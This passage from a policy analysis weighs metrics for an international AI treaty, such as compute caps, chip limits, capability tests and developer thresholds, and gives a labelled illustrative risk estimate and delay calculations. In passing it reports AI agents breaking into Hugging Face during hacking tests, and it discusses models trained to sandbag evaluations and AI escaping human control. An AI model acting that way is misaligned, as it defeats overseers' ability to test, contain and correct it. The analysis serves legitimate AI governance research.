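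Incident reports would be the easiest of these to agree on. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend a reporting system for harm that occurs after a model is released, arguing that even perfect safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome. A report comes too late to help the first victim, but it may protect later ones. Reporting also depends on the developer noticing the harm, and in this case the victim made the attack public before OpenAI had identified the attackers.

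For harms that grow with the number of AI agents, such as mass persuasion, that number tracks the danger better than the size of the original training run, so a limit on copies makes more sense. Such a limit would do nothing about misuse that needs only a few good answers from a model.

Copies of a model are hard to count because one set of chips can serve many users at once, and an agent can start other agents for parts of its task. Inspectors would probably have to count tokens or chips instead, which would bring the difficulties of monitoring inference. Small groups of agents would also need very little hardware. Sixteen H100s running a model with 100 billion parameters at a tenth of the chips' full speed could support about 160 agents that each write 50 tokens a second, ignoring the work of reading their inputs. Seven hundred such agents would need about 70 chips, though a larger model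 would need more. Scher and colleagues think clusters become difficult to find below a hundred chips.

### Tested capabilities

A treaty could ban models with particular dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a major cyberattack or doing AI research without human help. This limit would match the danger most closely. MIRI rejected it as the main limit only because nobody knows a model's abilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain the model. A developer could also cross a capability limit by accident, which is much less likely with a compute limit.

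Testing during training, which both Scholefield and colleagues and MIRI's draft provide for, would reduce the delay. By Ho and colleagues' average slope for Llama models, doubling the training compute adds about 0.12 to a model's capability score, roughly a ninth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Inspectors who tested a model at each doubling would therefore expect fairly small gains between tests. That slope compares finished models trained with the same method, so a half-trained model may behave differently. Inspectors would also have to test again after any post-training.

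Even a well-timed test can miss an ability. Scholefield and colleagues say a small change in how testers word a question can significantly change a model's score. Better software around the model can have a similar effect. AISI says its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers cannot reveal unknown ones, so they too choose compute as the main threshold.

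Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that cannot pass a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model might answer every question about a virus and still be unable to help a beginner make one. As long as testers get the model to do its best, the tests are more likely to flag a safe model than to miss a dangerous one, which is the better error for a cautious treaty. But false alarms are a problem for diplomacy, because a government is unlikely to give up a valuable model on the basis of an exam. Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether beginners with AI help could make a biological weapon. Such a trial would take time, and the question would come up again with each new model.

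Miotti and Wasil would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that its model is safe. That rule suits rivals who disagree about the risk, since neither has to prove that the other's model is dangerous. But it could amount to a ban if nobody knows what evidence of safety would be adequate.

Superintelligence is the hardest case because nobody can safely test whether a model could destroy humanity. Inspectors would instead have to test for warning signs, such as deception or the ability to do AI research, and decide how much of each to allow.

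Tests also bring their own risks. OpenAI was trying to measure its agents' hacking ability when the agents broke into Hugging Face. A treaty that relied on tests would require many more of them, on the most dangerous models, and would need strict containment rules.

Outsiders can check a test result only if they can run the test themselves, so a state must let its rival examine a model that may be a military or commercial secret. MIRI's draft would require such access only for monitored training runs, which are well below the frontier. A state that wanted to keep a model could also train it to do badly on the tests, and inspectors might not notice.

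### The developer

A rule could apply to certain companies regardless of which models they train. California's Senate Bill 53 partly works this way. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Hyperdimensional, which criticizes compute thresholds, concedes that they were a reasonable way to identify what the four largest companies would build over the next couple of years. A rule that covered large companies would not depend on predicting how they will train their models.

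It makes sense to place many safety duties on the developer. A rule for the whole company can cover the experiments that went into a model like GPT-5, which a rule about the final training run misses. It can also cover the company's security, internal use of models and tests. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI's 1,200 agents regardless of which model they used. Larsen and Dean's proposal to limit the share of compute a company uses to make AI more capable also applies to the developer.

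Bommasani and colleagues say that lawmakers should choose a threshold to suit their goal, and mention the number of users as another option. That number matters for harms such as manipulation, but much less for the danger from a model that a company uses only internally or that one criminal uses at home. They also want lawmakers to be able to replace a metric that stops working, which is sensible for a treaty too.

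A spending threshold is a poor measure for a treaty because it allows more compute as chips get cheaper. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 originally used only a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but later versions also required a training cost above $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the price of compute halved, it would buy 2.9 × 10^26. Allowing more compute over time was useful in a law meant to spare small companies, but in a treaty it would weaken the limit while better algorithms were already making the same compute more productive.

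A size threshold would also miss some small developers. A start-up with little revenue could fine-tune an open model for hacking, and a wealthy owner could fund a laboratory that earns nothing. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by counting a company's affiliates together, but a threshold low enough to catch everyone would also cover most of the software industry.

The larger gap in a developer rule is that it can miss governments' own projects. A treaty exists partly because governments may build dangerous AI themselves, but a defence ministry's laboratory has no revenue or customers. A government can read its own companies' accounts, but a rival cannot rely on those accounts, and even less on a published military budget. A state could also divide a project among several companies that each stay under the size limit. Within a treaty, a developer rule works best as a duty on each government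 to supervise its own companies, with chip inspections to check that nobody else is training large models.

### Combining limits

Many defenders of compute limits, including Heim and Koessler, and Scholefield and colleagues, already want to use them to select models for testing. This lets testers skip the thousands of small models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

Using compute to choose which models to test does not catch more dangerous models than compute alone. Suppose a compute filter selects 90% of the dangerous models, and the tests identify 80% of those. Together they catch 72%, because the treaty stops a model only if it fails both checks. A treaty that banned models for failing either check would catch 98% if the two checks made independent mistakes, but it would also ban more harmless models and require many more tests.

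MIRI's draft does something like this by combining its cap with the power to pause monitored runs. Dangerous models could still fall outside these controls, mainly those trained below 10^22 FLOP and those that exist before the treaty. The two checks may also miss the same models, since a new training method could produce a dangerous model with little compute and with abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

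Testing every monitored run would be a lot of work. Kumar and Manning count 54 notable models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2023, and their database leaves out many smaller ones. MIRI's monitoring would start ten times lower, at 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors could run quick general tests on most models and save the more demanding tests for the few that did unusually well for the compute used to train them.

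Tests can also help set the compute limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. If a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP matched the performance that took 10^24 FLOP last year, the limit would fall to 3 × 10^23. This needs only broad tests of ability, so it doesn't depend on anticipating every danger. Al Ramiah and colleagues still want a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The results would also not reflect any progress made in secret.

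Of the available options, a treaty would best fit the danger if it kept the compute cap, limited chips, tested models below the cap and set containment rules for the strongest existing models. Each part covers something the others miss, but every addition gives governments another reason not to sign. Better algorithms would also make both the cap and the chip limit less effective.

| Limit | Does it track the danger? | Can rivals verify it? | Known before harm is possible? | What escapes |
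|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, while methods stay the same | Yes for large runs, doubtful for small ones | Yes | Better methods, cheap post-training, heavy inference, existing models |
| Chips and clusters | Roughly, but covers both training and use | Probably down to 10,000 H100s; difficult below 100 | Yes | Small hidden clusters, training spread over many sites, better methods |
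| Number of models | Poorly, since one model can do the harm | Only for declared models | Yes | A single dangerous model and its copies |
| Running copies | Well for mass harms, poorly for harms that need a few answers | Only indirectly, through chips or tokens | Partly | Small groups of agents, weak containment |
| Tested capabilities | Best of the five alternatives | Only with access to the model | No, or only during training | Abilities that testers miss or developers hide |
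| Size of developer | Indirectly | Yes for companies, poorly for states | Yes | State laboratories, small teams |
| Compute filter, then tests | Well for models the filter selects | The filter is easier to check than the tests | Partly | Dangerous models below the filter |
| Compute cap, with tests below it | Better than either alone | Needs both chip inspections and access to models | Yes above the cap, partly below it | Existing models, runs too small to monitor |

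## How much does the mismatch reduce a treaty's expected benefit?

A treaty with a training cap would remove less risk than one that stopped every dangerous model. How much less depends on how a catastrophe would come about, and nobody has data on that. The estimate below therefore uses invented numbers, labelled as such, which readers can replace with their own to recalculate it.

### A route-by-route estimate

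Suppose a catastrophe could happen by five routes. Each route carries a share of the total risk, and a treaty that every relevant state joined and obeyed would block some fraction of that share. Effectiveness is the sum, over the five routes, of

share of the risk × fraction blocked

The table calculates this reduction for MIRI's draft, which combines a training cap of 10^24 FLOP with a post-training limit, a chip rule and a research ban. All the shares and fractions are invented. In the large-run case, half of the risk comes from new models trained above the cap. In the small-run case, only a quarter does, because better methods have made the other routes more dangerous.

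| Route | Fraction blocked | Share of risk, large-run case | Risk removed | Share of risk, small-run case | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training runs above the cap | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.238 |
| Post-training of existing models | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| Extra inference | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Small runs with better algorithms | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.060 | 0.25 | 0.100 |
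| Existing models as they are | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total (effectiveness) | | 1.00 | 0.645 | 1.00 | 0.498 |

The evidence supports only a rough fraction for each route. The cap forbids new large runs, and its fraction is 0.95 rather than 1 to allow for gaps in the counting rules. The post-training limit gets 0.60 because it would have stopped the run that produced DeepSeek-R1 but not the much smaller one behind Phi-4-reasoning. The draft doesn't limit inference, so the 0.20 reflects only the difficulty of doing a lot of it outside inspected data centres. The 0.40 for small runs is based on the assumption that the research ban holds back new methods but does little about better data. The treaty lets people keep using existing models, so it blocks none of the risk from them.

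Turning effectiveness into a benefit takes three more numbers:

10% baseline risk × 20% adoption × 70% compliance × 0.645 = 0.9 percentage points

The treaty would lower the expected risk from 10% to about 9.1%, a benefit of about 0.9 percentage points. With a perfect metric that blocked every route, the benefit would be 1.4 points. In the small-run case, the treaty's benefit is only 0.7 points. The mismatch therefore reduces the treaty's potential benefit by between a third and a half.

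The 10% baseline has some support. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats 10% as a reasonable minimum for a world without coordination, since survey answers presumably allow for some cooperation between governments. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed in an economic model of AI development, a judgement borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a 75% baseline, the mismatch would cut the treaty's risk reduction from 10.5 percentage points to 6.8, the same proportional loss as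 with a 10% baseline.

The 20% for adoption is generous. Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a plan for a verified US–China slowdown, which he discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Governments may find MIRI's cap harder to accept, because it aims to stop AI well before the level of top human experts, which Plan A would allow. At 5% adoption, the benefit falls to 0.2 points. The 70% for compliance has no source. Multiplying the factors also assumes that adoption, compliance and effectiveness are independent, but they may move together.

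Kokotajlo's numbers also allow a rough check on this estimate. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if Plan A happens, and he thinks it more likely than not that AI would escape human control if the race continued. Together, these figures imply that Plan A would remove at least 70% of the risk, compared with the 45% estimated here for MIRI's draft in the large-run case with 70% compliance. Either Kokotajlo expects higher compliance than this estimate assumes, or he expects Plan A to block more routes. Plan A would require companies to publish how they train their models, which would make better methods harder to hide.

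The estimate is most sensitive to the share of risk that comes from new large runs. Moving a tenth of the total risk from large runs to small ones lowers effectiveness by 0.055. If only a tenth of the risk came from large runs, and the rest were split among the other routes in the same proportions as in the small-run case, effectiveness would be 0.41 and the benefit 0.6 points. On these numbers, even a harsh critic of compute limits should expect a cap to remove some risk. In the large-run case, raising adoption from 20% to 31% would add as much benefit as a perfect metric would.

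### How much time a leaky cap buys

The table treats each catastrophe as either blocked or not, but a cap can also postpone one. Suppose the first superintelligence takes 10^30 FLOP of effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since today. Nobody knows the true figure, and this one is only for illustration. Developers start from 5 × 10^26, the compute used for Grok 4. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year, and developers get there in

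ln(10^30 / (5 × 10^26)) / ln(15) = 2.8 years.

Under a cap, training compute stays at 10^24 and only the algorithms improve:

ln(10^30 / 10^24) / ln(3) = 12.6 years.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years without a cap | Years with a cap of 10^24 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.8 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| 6x | 2.2 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| 10x | 1.9 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| 16x | 1.7 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 60x | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

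Even a cap with large gaps would delay developers by years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, developers relying on better algorithms alone would need 5.7 years to get back to Grok 4's level and another 6.9 to reach the equivalent of 10^30 FLOP, or 12.6 years in total.

The calculation assumes constant rates, full compliance and a cap that nobody changes. The assumed 5x annual growth in compute may be too fast, and if compute would have grown more slowly without a cap, the cap causes less delay. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030. If that run came five years after Grok 4, compute would have grown 3.3x a year, and the path without a cap would take half a year longer than calculated. Epoch AI notes in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that very large data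 centres take one to three years to build, and that Meta's Hyperion site will take four or five.

The calculation also ignores models trained before the agreement, which matters more. If developers could apply every new method to Grok 4, they would start at 5 × 10^26 instead of 10^24, and the delay would shrink to 4.1 years at 3x and to one year at 16x. These figures overstate the reduction, because many improvements help only when a developer trains a new model from scratch, and the post-training limit restricts the rest.

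The delay could also be longer than the table shows if a cap slows the search for better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. In its model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems could speed up their own development without more chips. It also concerns all the compute spent on experiments and training, which can keep growing under a cap on single runs.

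Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more pessimistic, concluding that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's draft, listed 36 inventions behind the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for each one's original publication. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. About half of the inventions would have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, or to eight H100s.

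Those totals leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and all work on post-training, so they understate the compute researchers used. Among inventions that used significant compute, the amount rose about 2.5x a year. On that trend, the typical one would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and a cap at that level might start to slow progress. But Barnett adds up all the experiments in a publication, while MIRI's cap applies to each run separately, so it would allow more compute per publication. If the cap did halve the pace of progress, from 3x a year to 1.7x, the 12.6 years would become 25.

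A delay reduces risk only if people use it to make AI safer. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. At 16x a year, MIRI's cap would provide less than five years of delay. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could learn to make superintelligence safe within a decade, but he thinks it plausible that they could do it in a few years with help from very many trustworthy expert-level AIs. A low cap would prevent people from building those AIs. Scher and colleagues accept that loss because they consider it an irresponsible gamble to count on early AIs that may be untrustworthy.

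Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that one year of safety research at the usual pace cuts the danger of every later model by 64%. Gan chose that rate to match the AI Futures Project's judgements and did not measure it. If safety research achieves nothing during a delay, the delay can do harm. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, rules that slowed development by a year without improving safety raised the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spent longer living with dangerous models.

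### Could a leaky cap do net harm?

If states adopted MIRI's draft and complied at 70%, it would cut a 10% risk to about 5.5% in the large-run case. A side effect would have to raise that remaining risk by 82% to cancel the benefit. In the small-run case, a 53% rise would be enough. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an online essay, complains that people who warn about side effects often leave unclear whether they think a pause would be harmful on balance or only less helpful than it looks. The treaty would be harmful on balance only if its side effects raised the remaining risk by more than these percentages.

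False assurance is the side effect most closely tied to the choice of metric. A government might treat any model under 10^24 FLOP as safe and spend less on testing, security or preparing for attacks. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes "regulatory theater" among the ways a pause could backfire. Belfield proposes several international institutions built on compute and says the case for them would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. An institution whose inspectors know how to count FLOP might well keep using that measure even after such improvements.

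Nobody seems to have estimated how much complacency from false assurance would add to the risk. If it raised the remaining risk by 20%, the treaty's expected benefit would fall from 0.9 to 0.7 points, about half the reduction caused by the mismatch itself. False assurance is more likely under a cap alone than under MIRI's draft, whose monitoring would give governments more information about small models than they have now.

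A cap could also push developers towards methods that are harder to detect, as naval limits pushed shipbuilders towards cruisers. Barnett thinks strong caps could plausibly shift research towards inventions that need little compute to develop and that mostly help AI systems with small training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that researchers could keep improving models through such methods even if the total supply of compute froze. By causing this shift, the treaty would speed up the progress that makes its cap too loose.

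The treaty's expected benefit could fall a lot if risk moved from large runs to small ones. If half of the risk that the cap blocks on large runs reappeared in small runs, where the treaty blocks only 40% of it, effectiveness in the large-run case would fall from 0.645 to 0.50, about the same as in the small-run case. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a developer forced to work at 10^24 FLOP is less dangerous than the same developer at 10^27. A research ban would help if states obeyed it, but otherwise it might drive the same work into secret laboratories.

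### What happens when the limits lift

The side effect critics discuss most is a hardware overhang, in which companies keep building data centres while a cap holds and can train much larger models as soon as it ends. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that cheap, abundant hardware would let more organisations, including small teams, afford to build a superintelligence.

Estimates of how much compute would be available after a pause or failed deal vary widely. Kokotajlo says that a race that resumed after a failed deal would have ten or even a hundred times more compute than before. A comment under *Against "argument from overhang risk"* claims that after a three-year pause, a training run of the same cost would be 64 times larger through hardware alone and 4,096 times larger with better algorithms. The hardware figure requires chips to become four times more cost-effective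 every year, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the real improvement at about 1.3x a year. At that rate, and with algorithms improving 3x a year, a run of the same cost would have about 59 times as much effective compute after three years.

Companies would probably spend more by then. Total compute capacity grew 2.6x in a recent year, according to Epoch AI, and three years of that growth would make it almost 18 times larger. On Ho and colleagues' average slope for Llama models, a training run 18 times larger than Grok 4's would add 0.48 to a model's capability score, a little less than half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If algorithms had also kept improving 3x a year, the gain would be about 1.03, nearly the whole gap. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but after a pause a developer might make a similar gain in one training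 run. Such a sudden jump would be dangerous because safety researchers would have no intermediate models to study.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, how bad an overhang would be depends on whether governments lift the limits suddenly or gradually, and on whether a developer that resumes returns to its old rate of progress or catches up to where it would have been. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* finds no examples. That is only modest evidence against a dramatic jump, because few other technologies have had a legal limit on one input while that input kept getting cheaper.

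In Gan's model, if safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start of an 18-month rush towards AI that outperforms top experts still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The developer resumes with more compute and passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause, so people spend less time exposed to each. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance of catastrophe, because people spend the pause exposed to a more dangerous model. This favours an early treaty, but the model assumes that the danger of a jump in capability depends on its size and not its speed. If rushing makes each step riskier, as people who worry about overhang believe, faster catch-up could add risk.

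An overhang can also weaken a treaty while it is in force, because a country that broke out in secret would have more chips with each month that passed. In the example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a rival that had stopped, but only 5.7 months two years into the pause. As the pause goes on, the rival has less time to respond, so it has to pay for more monitoring. Under Gan's assumed payoffs, both countries would find the agreement worth keeping for 18.9 months, or 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, far short of the decades MIRI has in mind.

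The obvious remedy is to limit chips as well as training. The essay *We're not ready* favours a worldwide pause that also covers building more AI hardware, and expresses less confidence that a partial pause would be good. MIRI's draft permits limits on chips but does not require them. Kokotajlo would let construction continue and arrange for the new data centres to be destroyed if the deal collapsed. The rival would either hold kill switches for them, or they would be built in third countries where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. Governments may not want to pay for data centres on those terms.

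Ending the treaty in stages would also help. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits only after years of successful alignment work, and letting one internationally monitored project go first. Limits on research need the same care. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that if advanced AI is near, pausing work on software efficiency can greatly increase the maximum speed of a later takeoff.

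### The price of a lower limit

Drafters could block more small runs by lowering the cap. Suppose a lower cap doubled the fractions blocked for small runs and for extra inference, to 0.8 and 0.4. Effectiveness would rise to 0.725 in the large-run case and 0.64 in the small-run case, adding 0.1 and 0.2 points to the expected benefit. To block even half of the inventions on Barnett's list, the cap would have to fall to GPT-2's level, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/500 of MIRI's cap.

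The cost of such limits is harder to put in the same units. Gan estimates that the cheapest way to stay under a monthly ceiling on risk and meet a deadline on delay would cost customers 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years, provided safety research is as productive as assumed. If regulators could not rule out that it was a third less productive, the cost would be 13%, and customers would lose all the value of those services in the first two years. These figures are for a temporary slowdown at the frontier. A permanent cap far below the frontier would cost more, though most of the loss would be in services that nobody has yet.

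Scher and colleagues expect losses for industry and financial markets, and concede that the United States would give up its lead in AI. Kokotajlo doubts that a halt would feel like stagnation. He thinks AI frozen at its present abilities would still change the world over 20 years as much as the internet did.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest argument against waiting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and a superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths, so people now living could be better off accepting even a high chance of catastrophe than a long delay. The argument counts only the interests of existing people, so it is much weaker for anyone who also cares about the future generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom warns against reading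 it as policy advice.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares conditions for lifting a treaty's limits and argues that an accurate condition matters more to governments that expect large benefits from AI, because they would gain more from ending the limits safely. Under a low cap with a vague end date, these governments would give up harmless work without knowing when they could resume it.
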